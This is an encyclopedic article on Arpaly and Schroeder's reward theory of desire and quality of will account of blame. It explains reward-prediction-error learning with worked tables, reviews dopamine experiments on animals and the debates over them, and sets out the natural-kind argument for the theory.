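# The Reward Theory of Desire and the Quality of Will Account of Blame (Arpaly and Schroeder)

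## What desires are and what the two theories claim

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend both the reward theory of desire and the quality of will account of blame. These are positions in moral psychology, the branch of philosophy that studies the mental states behind good and bad actions. The theory of desire explains what it is to want something, and it draws on the neuroscience of how animals learn from reward. The theory of blame holds that what people deserve depends on what they want. Arpaly and Schroeder combine the two in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), where they side with appetite in the old debate over whether a moral mind depends mainly on reason or appetite.

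Suppose Nora wants tea. She will probably make herself a cup. If she can't do it right away, she will feel the urge to. The thought of tea will please her and the lack of it will bother her a little, her mind will keep drifting back to it, and tea will strike her as a good idea. The example comes from Schroeder's entry *Desire* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nearly everyone agrees that desires usually have these effects, but philosophers disagree about which of them, if any, makes Nora's state a desire and which merely tend to accompany it.

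Most theorists hold that people strictly want states of affairs, not things. If Nora wants a cup of tea, she wants that she drink one soon. Owning a cup she never drinks would not satisfy her, nor would drinking one in ten years. Definitions in this literature therefore use the phrase "to desire that P", where P is a state of affairs. Some philosophers object that animals plainly have desires but may not grasp anything so elaborate. The usual reply is that if an owl wants a vole, there is still a fact about what would satisfy the owl, presumably eating the vole soon.

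### Kinds of desire

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. For example, a father may want his daughter to do well both for her own sake and because he would lie awake if she were doing badly. He desires her welfare intrinsically, but also instrumentally, as a means to sleeping well.

The third kind is what Arpaly and Schroeder call a realizer desire, which is a desire for something because it would be an instance of what one intrinsically desires. Suppose a woman is lying in bed while a drunk shouts in the street. She wants to shout back, but she also wants to keep quiet. If she wants to keep quiet so that nobody throws rocks at her window, that desire is instrumental. But suppose she also wants, for its own sake, to be a civil and tolerant person. If she wants to keep quiet because doing so is itself civil, and not because it will lead to civility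 later, she has a realizer desire.

Their theory covers only intrinsic desires, because they regard the other two kinds as "mere manifestations" of a person's intrinsic desires combined with beliefs (quoted in Jeremy Pober, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, 2024). If Nora wants to go to the shop for tea and then finds a full tin in the cupboard, her desire to go to the shop disappears, but what she wants for its own sake hasn't changed.

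It is not always obvious which desires are intrinsic, and Nora's may not be. Schroeder argued in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that even a desire for food is instrumental, because it comes and goes with appetite. On this view, a hungry person wants a steady internal state for its own sake, with blood sugar and salt near their set points. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought it a stretch to say this of a hungry child reaching for a roll, and it does sound odd. Clearer examples of intrinsic desires are wanting one's children to flourish or one's team to win.

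Desires can also be standing or occurrent. Ben spends two or three months wanting a new pair of skates before he gets them. For most of that time he is asleep, at work, or thinking about something else. His desire is then a standing desire, one he has even though it isn't affecting him. When he passes a shop window and stops, the desire is occurrent, meaning that it now affects his thoughts, feelings or actions. A person can have an occurrent desire without acting on it, as when someone gets up to make breakfast while thinking longingly of staying in bed.

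Arpaly and Schroeder write mainly about standing desires, which they take to be real. Some philosophers say that only occurrent desires are real and that "standing desire" is a name for a tendency to produce them. But standing desires seem to explain some of what people notice. For example, a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter catches Nora's eye, though she wasn't thinking about tea. The natural explanation, which Arpaly and Schroeder accept, is that she already wanted to know what tea was around.

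Desires also differ in strength, which matters for a theory that makes blame depend on how much people care. The push toward action is an imperfect measure of a desire's strength because it varies with things that seem irrelevant. A very sleepy mother may be slower to help her daughter, but few would conclude that she wants her daughter's welfare less until she wakes up. On a theory that treats action as only an effect of desire, her desire can stay equally strong while having less influence for a while.

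Desires are usually distinguished from beliefs by their direction of fit, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. Suppose Nora believes that the tin is full. If it is empty, her belief is wrong and she should change it. She also wants a cup of tea. If there is no cup of tea, nothing is wrong with her desire, and the world is what should change. So beliefs should fit the world, and the world should fit desires. Philosophers disagree about what this metaphor means in literal terms. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, report that the standard reading is about motivation, so that when a desire and the world don't match, the person should act to make them match. This reading makes action part of what a desire is, so anyone who thinks action isn't essential to desire will want a different one.

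### Six theories of what a desire is

Each of the main theories identifies Nora's desire with one or more of the things that normally go with it.

- Action-based: to want tea is to tend to do whatever one believes will get one tea.
- Pleasure-based: to want tea is to tend to feel pleasure when it seems that one has tea and displeasure when it seems that one doesn't.
- Good-based: to want tea is to believe that having it is good or, in the version that Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie defend, for having it to appear good, much as a stick in water appears bent.
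- Attention-based: to want tea is for one's attention to keep going to apparent reasons for having it, an idea that comes from T. M. Scanlon.
- Learning-based: to want tea is to use representations of having tea to drive reward-based learning.
- Holistic: to want tea is to have enough of the features that people associate with desire, none of which is required.

The action-based theory is the most widely held. Lauria and Deonna call it the main dogma about desire and complain that philosophers more often presuppose it than defend it. Nobody would come up with Arpaly and Schroeder's learning-based theory by reflecting on an ordinary desire, such as a desire for tea. Schroeder concedes this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he ranks it the least plausible of the six theories before any evidence is considered. People don't acquire the idea of desire by hearing about reward-based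 learning. He answers that desire may be a natural kind, a grouping that is useful for scientific explanation and prediction. If so, its nature could be as far from the everyday idea of it as H₂O is from the everyday idea of water.

### The two theories and how they connect

According to the reward theory, to desire something intrinsically is to be organised so that representing it tends to raise the signals that drive reward-based learning. Roughly, these signals indicate that what just happened was better than expected. Such a desire normally leads a creature to try to get the thing, enjoy it and dwell on it, but a creature could in principle have the desire without any of these effects.

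According to the quality of will account, people deserve praise for acting rightly when they act out of good will, and blame for acting wrongly when their action shows ill will or moral indifference. Good will is an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, conceived in the relevant way. Ill will is the same sort of desire for what is wrong or bad, and moral indifference is having too little good will.

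Both theories use the word "desire", and the book depends on its meaning the same thing in each. According to Richard Holton's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the argument begins with the claim that to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic desire. Next, good will consists of intrinsic desires for the right ends. Praise for a good action then depends on whether good will produced it, and a virtuous person has a lot of good will and no ill will.

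Arpaly and Schroeder's main argument against philosophers who give the central role to reasoning is a regress. Suppose that acting for a reason always required deliberating first. People also deliberate for reasons, so they would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end, and nobody would ever start. Holton thinks this argument has some force but finds it inconclusive, since regress arguments are hard to establish and the opponents have several possible replies. Holton puts more weight on the positive case for desire, which seems right, because showing that deliberation isn't always necessary would not show that desire is sufficient.

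Other recent defenders of desire have usually counted only the desires a person wants to have, or believes she would have if she were fully rational. Harry Frankfurt's work on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, is the best-known source of this approach. For Arpaly and Schroeder, an intrinsic desire for the right thing is enough on its own, even in someone who disapproves of having it.

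If acting well is acting on the right intrinsic desires, then a mistake about which states are intrinsic desires leads to a mistake about who deserves praise or blame. For example, the crudest action-based theory counts any tendency to bring something about as a desire, so a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. If desires also reveal the quality of a person's will, her stutter becomes evidence about her character. More careful action-based theories avoid this result, but Pober argues that the same kind of mistake occurs with addiction, where a seemingly technical change to the reward theory alters how much of an excuse the addict has.

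Arpaly and Schroeder don't claim that moral facts rest on desires, or that people ought to satisfy the desires they have. They also take no position on which actions are right, so someone who thinks morality is about consequences and someone who thinks it is about respect could both accept their account of blame while disagreeing about what is right.

### Where the theories came from

The terms "good will" and "ill will" come from P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture to the British Academy in May 1962. His subject was whether blame would still make sense if determinism were true. He started from the ordinary fact that people care a great deal about one another's attitudes. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, he observed, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt or malice, but I will feel a resentment in the second case that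 I won't feel in the first. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes "reactive attitudes". They are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do.

This let him explain excuses. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that the man who trod on the hand could have caused the injury while having as much regard for others as anyone could ask. We can accept either excuse and still see him as a responsible person like any other. "He's only a child" suggests instead that resentment is the wrong sort of response to him in general.

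Arpaly and Schroeder keep Strawson's trio of good will, ill will and indifference. Strawson called his remarks commonplaces and his language unscientific, and he offered no theory of what good will is made of. Arpaly and Schroeder propose to explain it in terms of intrinsic desire.

The theory of desire has a separate ancestor in Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Dretske wanted to know how a state inside an animal could cause behaviour because of what it represents. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. When the bird pecks at one while exploring and it tastes good, a connection forms between that state and pecking. In his fifth chapter, as Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Dretske identified a "pure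 desire" for an outcome with the tendency for such connections to form when a movement produces that outcome. The bird's desire for the taste is therefore its tendency to learn movements that produce the taste.

Schroeder presents his theory as a development of Dretske's, which he says is not a complete theory of desire. Lauria and Deonna read Dretske differently and list his *Explaining Behavior* among works that treat desire as essentially motivation. Their reading is understandable, since the book is about the causes of behaviour.

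Ludwig raised a worry about Dretske's account, on which explaining an action by the agent's reasons means citing facts about how the agent learned. If a person who came into existence five minutes ago opened a window, it would still be natural to explain this by saying that she wanted fresh air. The reward theory seems less vulnerable to this worry, because it identifies a desire with how a creature is organised now and doesn't require any particular history.

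Arpaly and Schroeder took their doctorates at Stanford, where Dretske supervised Schroeder's dissertation. They first worked out the two halves of the view in separate books. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argued that praise and blame depend on the quality of a person's will. Her best-known case is Huckleberry Finn, who protects the escaped slave Jim while believing that he ought to turn him in. The reviewer of her next book, *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews singles out her claim that people can deserve praise or blame without deliberative self-control. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder distinguished action, pleasure and reward as the three faces, and argued from the neuroscience that reward is the essential one.

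*In Praise of Desire* begins with a part on reason. The next part, on desire, builds on Schroeder's book, and the third, on virtue, covers credit and blame. The last part, on puzzles, discusses inner struggle and addiction. Addiction is a hard case for Arpaly and Schroeder's view because addicts appear to want drugs more than they want to do right, yet most people blame them less than they would blame someone who did the same things for the sake of a football match.

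## Reward as whatever drives a certain kind of learning

In everyday speech, a reward is either a bonus for doing well, such as chocolate for good school marks, or something that makes a person happy. In *Reward*, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz (2015) mentions both meanings but finds them too narrow for research. He starts instead from what rewards do, and the first function he lists is learning, because rewards lead a creature to return for more.

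Arpaly and Schroeder explain desire in terms of reward, so they need to define reward. For them, something is a reward if it triggers a particular sort of learning, the sort people mean when they say "he learned to speak more in class". The pupil spoke, something good happened, perhaps a nod from the teacher, and he became more likely to speak again, without having learned a fact.

Arpaly and Schroeder give the example, which Pober quotes, of Juan, a beginner dancing with someone more experienced. Juan sees his partner coming toward him and takes a matching step back. His partner smiles and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, then the smile, or something it signifies, such as his partner's approval, is a reward for him. The next time his partner approaches, Juan will be a little more likely to step back.

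Under this definition, the smile is a reward for Juan only if his brain responds to it in the right way. He hasn't won anything, and he need not have enjoyed the smile. If another beginner's brain didn't respond to smiles in that way, the same smile would not be a reward for him, even if his partner meant it kindly.

A reward in the technical sense can also arrive without any effort, although people usually earn prizes. And while a person can win a prize before hearing about it, nothing counts as a technical reward until the brain represents it, because until then it has no effect on learning.

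The learner doesn't need to understand what caused the reward. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, describes B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment, in which pigeons got food at regular intervals no matter what they did. One pigeon kept walking round its cage and another kept thrusting its head into a corner, because food had happened to arrive just after they did these things. Juan could likewise pick up a pointless habit of tossing his head if he happened to do it just before his partner smiled.

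### From a smile to a changed disposition

The process starts with representations in any format, so the sight of the smile and the thought that the dance is going well can both contribute. From these and signals from inside the body, Juan's reward system computes how much reward he is receiving now. It compares this amount with the reward it expected a moment earlier, based on what was then in view. It then sends out a learning signal that strengthens or weakens the dispositions that were just active, here Juan's disposition to step back when his partner approaches.

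In the simplest version, the comparison is a subtraction:

signal = r − V

Here r is the received reward and V is the expected reward. The signal is positive if Juan gets more than he expected, zero if he gets exactly what he expected, and negative if he gets less. Expectations change as well as dispositions. After each trial, the system moves its expectation part of the way toward what happened:

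new V = V + α × signal

The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the expectation moves. Suppose an animal with a learning rate of 0.2 expects nothing at the start and gets a drop of juice worth 1 on every trial.

| Trial | Expected reward before the juice | Signal | Expected reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
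| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.74 |

The juice is the same every time, but the signal shrinks because the expectation gets closer to the actual reward. If the experimenter withheld the juice on the seventh trial, the signal would be 0 − 0.74, or −0.74.

The subtraction explains an effect that psychologists call blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that food always follows a light. The experimenter then turns on a sound together with the light, and food follows as before. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) report in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that the rat's behaviour shows it still expects food after the light but has learned nothing about the sound. The light had already made the rat fully expect the food, so the signal was zero and drove no new learning. If learning depended only on how often two things occur together, the rat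 would have learned about the sound too.

This doesn't explain why the juice is worth 1. In a video game, someone has decided how many points a player gets for finishing a level, but nobody awards points to Juan, who sees the smile as he sees anything else. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas says it is an open problem where animals' rewards come from. Evolution may have produced mechanisms that turn some sensations, such as the taste of food, into rewards. People may also set goals, such as getting married, and treat progress toward them as rewarding. Haas assumes only that brains somehow assign rewards, and that the person need not do so consciously. A theory that explains desire in terms of reward needs at least this assumption, because reward has to depend on the creature as well as on its surroundings.

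### When the signal comes before the reward

The simple subtraction compares an expectation with an outcome and ignores time, but long before the outcome arrives, animals often learn that their prospects have improved. Haas borrows an example from Richard Sutton, who helped invent the method that deals with this. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday. If by Tuesday she thinks the chance is only 60%, she doesn't have to wait until Saturday to learn from the change. She already has reason to think Monday's forecast was too high, and she can give a lower one the next time a Monday looks like that.

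This method, temporal-difference learning, uses a longer formula:

signal = r + γV(next) − V(now)

As before, r is the reward arriving now. V(now) is all the reward the system expected from this moment on, including any due now, and V(next) is all the reward it expects from the next moment on. The symbol γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the further off it is. The formula adds the reward that has just arrived to the discounted reward still expected, then subtracts the total the system had expected.

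Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 always follows a little later. The animal has fully learned this, and for simplicity γ is 1.

| Moment | r | V(next) | V(now) | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Waiting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Early in training, the signal came only when the juice arrived. Now it comes at the light, which is the animal's first sign of the juice, and the juice itself produces no signal. If the juice doesn't come, the signal is negative at the moment the juice was due. With γ below 1, the signal at the light would be smaller, and a longer wait would shrink it further.

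A reward is better defined as whatever the system counts as r than as whatever produces a positive signal on a given occasion. Under the second definition, the light would be a reward and the familiar juice would not. Familiar juice still adds 1 to the sum, though the expectation cancels it out, and that is why its absence makes a difference. Haas (2023) makes a similar distinction in *The Evaluative Mind*. Drinking coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans probably isn't, though it has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee.

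### Schultz's recordings from monkeys

The formulas come from psychology and computer science. They matter to the philosophy of desire because some cells in the midbrain behave very much as the longer formula predicts. These cells release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other brain cells respond and how the connections between them change. They lie mostly in two neighbouring areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and send fibres to many parts of the brain, including those that control movement.

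Schultz and colleagues recorded from single dopamine cells in alert monkeys. An untrained monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get juice. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the cells fired a burst when the light came on but didn't respond to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fired less than usual at the moment when the juice would have come.

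That moment was more than a second after the light, and nothing happened in between to mark it. So the cells' activity depended on when the juice was due, not only on whether it was due. In further tests, the experimenters delivered expected juice half a second early or late, and the cells fired in response to it again. Their firing also fell below its normal rate at the usual time, but only if the juice was late. This makes sense, since a monkey that has already had its juice has no reason to expect more at the usual time.

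The response to juice fades gradually as the monkey learns. When monkeys had to learn by trial and error which of two new pictures earned juice, half the cells tested responded to the juice in the early trials. Only about one in eight did so when the pictures were familiar.

Results from other tasks were less tidy. In *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993) taught three harder tasks to two monkeys that already knew a simple light-and-lever task. A light above one of two levers showed which one to touch, and in the hardest task the monkey had to remember the right lever for a second or more after the light went out. While the monkeys were learning, 25% of 76 cells responded to the juice, compared with 9% of 163 after the monkeys had learned. The change is in the right direction, but most of the cells didn't respond to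 the juice at either stage. The 1997 paper, by contrast, reports that each type of response it describes occurred in 55 to 80% of the cells.

In 1993 the experimenters explained these results in terms of attention and motivation, not prediction errors. They denied that the cells represented an expectation of reward, because the cells did not stay active while the monkey waited. On the later interpretation, the cells shouldn't stay active, because the expectation isn't changing during the wait and so the signal is zero. This supports the formula, since it explains a finding that its future defenders had first interpreted differently. But their first explanation also shows that the recordings alone didn't require the prediction-error interpretation.

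The cells responded in the same way to apple and to juice, so their bursts carry no information about which reward has come. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal relying on this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. The cells also showed no such bursts for puffs of air or drops of salt water, which monkeys dislike. Arpaly and Schroeder account for unpleasant things with a separate punishment system that runs alongside the reward system, and they connect it with aversion.

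### Learning to hear a tone

Most of these examples involve learning to do something. If all reward learning did, it would be natural to define a reward as whatever makes a creature repeat an action, and reward would then depend on action. Tan, who defends Schroeder's view, therefore relies on a rat experiment that Shaowen Bao, Vincent Chan and Michael Merzenich published in 2001.

The experimenters played 9 kHz tones to seven rats and electrically stimulated each rat's ventral tegmental area less than a second after each tone. They did this for two hours a day over twenty days. The rats didn't have to do anything. Afterwards, the experimenters mapped the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound. In the trained rats, about 33% of the primary auditory cortex responded best to tones near 9 kHz, compared with about 23% in untreated rats, and the areas for neighbouring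 pitches had shrunk. A second region, which barely responded to tones in untreated rats, had become sharply tuned to 9 kHz.

Tones alone and stimulation alone had no such effect. Tones paired with stimulation also had no effect in three rats that got drugs blocking dopamine receptors before each session. The order mattered too. When the experimenters played a 4 kHz tone before the stimulation and a 9 kHz tone after it, the area for 4 kHz grew and the area for 9 kHz shrank. Juan's case has the same order, since the smile strengthens the step that came before it and not whatever he does next.

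The experiment is good evidence that dopamine can drive changes in perception as well as in action, but weaker evidence about where it does so. Tan writes that the drugs blocked receptors in the auditory cortex, but the experimenters gave the drugs to the whole animal. They also warned that the ventral tegmental area has connections to other systems that can reshape the cortex, so the effect may have been indirect. A larger area of cortex for a tone also doesn't by itself mean that a rat hears the tone better.

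Work on vision helps fill this last gap. *Stimulation of the ventral tegmental area induces visual cortical plasticity* describes earlier brain-imaging studies in which researchers paired stimulation of this area with a visual feature irrelevant to the task. The visual cortex came to represent the feature more strongly, and perception improved. This is a reason to call the change learning, even though nobody was rewarded for noticing the feature.

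### What dopamine signals

The definition of reward doesn't mention dopamine, so a creature with a quite different brain could have rewards as long as something in it did the same job. But Arpaly and Schroeder say that dopamine cells do this job in mammals, and much of their theory's appeal comes from the claim that scientists have found a real system that does it. If the cells do something else, the theory may have identified the wrong system or misdescribed the right one.

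Some of the older evidence fits more than one account. Schultz and colleagues note that rats will press a bar to stimulate their own dopamine system, and that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs are slower to learn to press a bar for food. But a rat that presses the bar less may have learned less, or it may want the food less.

Berridge (2006), in *The debate over dopamine's role in reward*, compares the views that dopamine produces pleasure, that it drives learning, and that it makes an animal want things, and he defends the third. In his view, dopamine gives "incentive salience" to whatever the animal associates with a reward, so a light that predicts juice becomes attractive and the animal is drawn to pursue the juice. The dopamine burst when the light appears would then be the start of wanting rather than a correction to an expectation.

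It is hard to choose between the two accounts by recording from cells, because both allow for a burst of firing when the light comes on. Berridge needs cases in which a change in dopamine immediately changes how hard an animal pursues something, before it has learned anything new. Defenders of the learning account need cases in which a brief change in dopamine affects what the animal does later, when dopamine is back to normal. Both accounts could be right, since the same cells might affect both motivation and learning.

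One test of this kind involved stimulating dopamine cells directly. Pan, a neuroscientist in the Dudman laboratory, found that stimulation at the time of a reward could be enough to make an animal start seeking the reward and keep seeking it. Stimulation in place of a cue neither made the animal seek the reward nor worked as an informative signal. This favours the idea that dopamine drives learning over the idea that a burst of it simply switches on pursuit. But Berridge could reply that if dopamine makes a cue attractive, a burst without a cue gives the animal nothing to be attracted to.

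There is also evidence that dopamine drives learning about more than reward. Kutlu et al. (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli cause dopamine release in mice, and that the response fades as the mice get used to them. Mice learn more slowly about a stimulus they are already used to. Raising or lowering dopamine while the stimulus was still new changed how well the mice later learned about it. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented a cue just after a reward instead of before it. Animals normally associate the two, but they didn't when the experimenters suppressed dopamine cells as the reward gave way to the cue. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal, not a signal of value. By 2025, research on rats and humans had added support for the view that dopamine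 also helps with learning features of a reward unrelated to its value.

These findings are awkward for a careless version of the definition. If anything that raises dopamine and leads to learning is a reward, then a dull new tone is a reward, and the reward theory implies that the mouse wants it. Arpaly and Schroeder can avoid this by specifying that they mean learning in which a disposition grows stronger because something good followed. But they then have to explain how this kind of learning differs from others without using dopamine as the test.

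Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, went further and denied that dopamine signals prediction errors at all. They suggest that animals learn mostly by looking back. When something important happens, such as the arrival of a drop of sugar water, the animal searches its memory for what came before, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. Looking back can give a different result from looking forward. For example, every pizza delivery to a house may start with a ring of the doorbell, even though most rings don't lead to pizza.

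The two accounts predict the same thing in most experiments, so Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice for which the predictions should differ. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds on average. On the prediction-error account, the first drops should cause the biggest response because they are the least expected, and the response should then decline slightly. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice licked up the sugar water eagerly from the first drop, which counts against the possible defense that they had to find out it was good.

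In another test, mice learned that sugar water came 3 seconds after a sound, and the experimenters then permanently lengthened the wait to 9 seconds. A more distant reward should count for less, so the dopamine response to the sound should have shrunk. The mice learned the new timing quickly, but the response didn't change significantly. When the experimenters stopped providing sugar water, the sound kept causing dopamine release long after the mice had stopped licking in anticipation.

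How damaging these results are depends partly on how a model divides up time. The longer formula gives a prediction only after someone decides what counts as a moment and what the animal expects at each one. Schultz and colleagues admitted in 1997 that almost nothing was known about how brains represent a stimulus over time. Jeong and colleagues see this as the weak point of the whole approach, but it also gives the approach's defenders a way to reply.

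Another of their tests shows how such a reply works. They kept giving sugar water after every sound but added extra drops in between, and the response to the sound fell. If the model covers only the period from the sound to the sugar water, nothing in that period has changed, so the response should stay the same. But suppose the animal also has expectations between sounds. Before the extra drops are added, it expects nothing between sounds, so the sound raises its expectation from 0 to 1, a signal of +1. If the extra drops raise the expectation between sounds to 0.4, the sound adds only 0.6, and the smaller response is still a prediction error.

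Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, weakened the link between one cue and its reward in rats but left a second cue-reward pair unchanged. The dopamine response to the first cue fell, and they thought the causal account fitted their results better than a standard prediction-error model. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Mice responded less to the original cue when extra rewards came without warning, but they responded as much as before when a different cue preceded the extra rewards. That is hard to explain if the mice were only looking back from each reward, because in both cases many rewards came without the original cue.

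Prediction error is still the standard account. *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter from Samuel Gershman's laboratory, presents dopamine as the error signal for learning in the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions. Pober grants that Berridge and Jeong have raised doubts about whether Schroeder's brain areas compute reward. But he says that nobody to his knowledge has challenged the idea that brains process and predict reward values, and concludes that the error model is safe. This seems too confident, because Jeong and colleagues accept that some things matter to an animal from birth and that animals come to predict them, but reject the error model.

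If they are right, Juan's smile can still be a reward in the sense of something his brain is organised to learn from, but r − V would misdescribe how he learns from it. To show this, they would need results that prediction errors can't explain under any reasonable way of dividing up time. Their opponents would need to choose one way of dividing it up in advance and get all eleven results from it, because a model is hard to refute if they can change how it treats time after each experiment.

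## The reward theory and the argument for it

According to the reward theory, to have an intrinsic desire for P is "to constitute P as a reward" (*In Praise of Desire*, quoted by Pober). Whether something is a reward depends on how a particular brain responds to it, as with the smile of Juan's partner, which is why the definition uses the verb "constitute".

The theory similarly defines being averse to P as constituting P as a punishment, which isn't the same as wanting the opposite of P. Vlaovic's thesis *Utility Comparisons Naturalized* (2006), which Schroeder supervised, illustrates the difference with two imaginary American voters. Smith wants the Republican candidate to lose, while Jones is averse to having a Republican in office. If the Republican loses, Smith feels joy and Jones feels relief. If the Republican wins, Smith is disappointed and Jones is anxious.

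The punishment half of the theory has less scientific support because nobody has clearly identified the cells that send punishment signals. Schroeder still left them off his map of how the brain produces action in his 2017 chapter *Empirical Evidence against a Cognitivist Theory of Desire and Action*, in Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire*.

Given the technical definition of reward, the reward theory is that a person intrinsically desires P if representing P, in perception or thought, tends to raise her brain's learning signals above what they would otherwise be.

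On the reward theory, a standing desire is a lasting fact about a person's brain. In Vlaovic's example, Ali wants his wife to become prime minister of Canada. He still wants this when he is fast asleep and not representing anything about her, because representing her victory would still raise his learning signals. Pober compares a desire of this kind to a light bulb with a switch. Representing P flips the switch, the learning signal is the light, and the desire is the bulb, which is there whether or not it is on. So a single burst of dopamine can't be a standing desire, though Pober thinks it might be an occurrent one.

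The fuller version also explains how people can desire what they fully expect. Suppose a father wants his daughter to do well at school, and she has done well for so long that he fully expects it. If her success is worth 1, the expected and actual rewards are both 1, so the signal is zero. On this version, he still wants her to do well, because without her success the signal would have been 0 − 1, or −1, so representing it has raised the signal by 1. Similarly, a salary that exactly covers someone's spending contributes to her bank balance even though the balance never goes up.

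### How much someone wants something

On the reward theory, the stronger a desire for P, the larger a reward P is. If his daughter's success is a reward of size 1 in the father's reward system and a win for his football team is a reward of size 0.2, he wants her success five times as much. The size of the reward determines how much the representation can change connections in his brain. How intensely he feels the desire and how strongly it motivates him are only evidence of its strength.

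Vlaovic considers how a scientist might measure how much someone wants P. Asking her to think about P and measuring how much dopamine her brain releases would fail, because dopamine cells fire at a baseline rate anyway and the signal depends on what she expects. Vlaovic illustrates a better method with Jack, a stamp collector who is missing one rare stamp. The scientist first convinces Jack that he has no chance of getting the stamp, and arranges for everything else to go just as he expects. Then she hands him the stamp. Jack's expected reward from the stamp was zero, so the rise in dopamine above baseline indicates how much he wanted it. Nobody could make the rest of Jack's life that predictable, but the procedure gives "how much he wants it" a definite meaning.

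The theory can also handle cases in which feelings are a poor guide to desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who feels terrible at the thought of a dog biting her child but less bad at the thought of chicken pox, though she thinks the two would do about equal harm. She presumably doesn't care less about her child's welfare when thinking about chicken pox. She half expects chicken pox, as most parents do, and that blunts her reaction.

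Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, accepts that power over learning is one thing people may mean by the strength of a desire, but denies that it is the only one. A desire can also be strong because a person feels it intensely, because it readily moves her to act, or because it lasts for years or keeps coming back. Burdman thinks that no single measure is the true one and that which one to use depends on the purpose.

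This would be a problem for Arpaly and Schroeder's account of blame, which depends on how much people care about what is right. One woman's concern for others might strongly affect her learning, while another's might affect it less but return every day. If Burdman is right, there may be no single answer to which of them has more good will. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that how long a desire lasts is different from how strong it is. That seems right about duration, but it is less convincing about the power to move someone to act, which is how most theorists measure a desire's strength.

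### The argument from natural kinds

As Koi notes in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder admit that an unconscious response to something as a reward hardly sounds like a desire for it. Their argument for the theory starts from what scientists have found in the brain:

1. Intrinsic desires are whatever single natural kind causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that people associate with desire.
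2. In human beings, the reward system is that common cause.
3. The production of learning signals is what makes the reward system the kind of thing it is.
4. So to have an intrinsic desire for P is to be in a state of the reward system that makes representations of P contribute to learning signals.

On the first premise, "desire" works the way many philosophers think "water" does. Before chemistry, people picked out water as the clear, drinkable stuff that fills lakes and falls as rain. Chemists then discovered that it is H₂O. Those familiar features helped people identify water, but they don't make it water. Steam is water although nobody can drink it, and a clear, drinkable liquid that wasn't H₂O would not be water. Arpaly and Schroeder think impulses to act, feelings and shifts of attention are like water's familiar features. Desires commonly cause them but don't consist in them.

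The conclusion is not quite automatic, because the reward system computes both received and expected reward. Pober accepts that desires are states of this system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder identify them with the wrong one.

Vlaovic describes a shorter argument from Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire*. The best way to reward someone is to give her something she really wants, and getting what she wants affects her in much the same way as getting a reward. So it seems rewards are simply the things people desire, and if they are, the science of reward should reveal what desire is.

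Leonard Katz, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2005, objected that this argument conflates two senses of "reward". An ordinary reward is something a person deserves or has worked for, and it changes her behaviour because she consciously expects more of the same. Learning from a reward in the technical sense requires none of this. Katz seems to be right, but the numbered argument avoids the problem because it never relies on the ordinary sense.

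### Evidence that the reward system is the common cause

The evidence about action is the most detailed. In his 2017 chapter, Schroeder traces the causes of a movement back from the muscles into the brain. Suppose a woman walks into her office and sees a new book on her desk. The motor areas of her cortex respond by preparing several movements, such as reaching for the book or saying "book". The basal ganglia hold all of these back by default. The sight of the book also affects her orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes that seems to work out how much reward has arrived, and this area influences her dopamine cells. The dopamine signal combines with what she sees and thinks in the basal ganglia, which then stop holding back one of the movements, and she reaches for the book.

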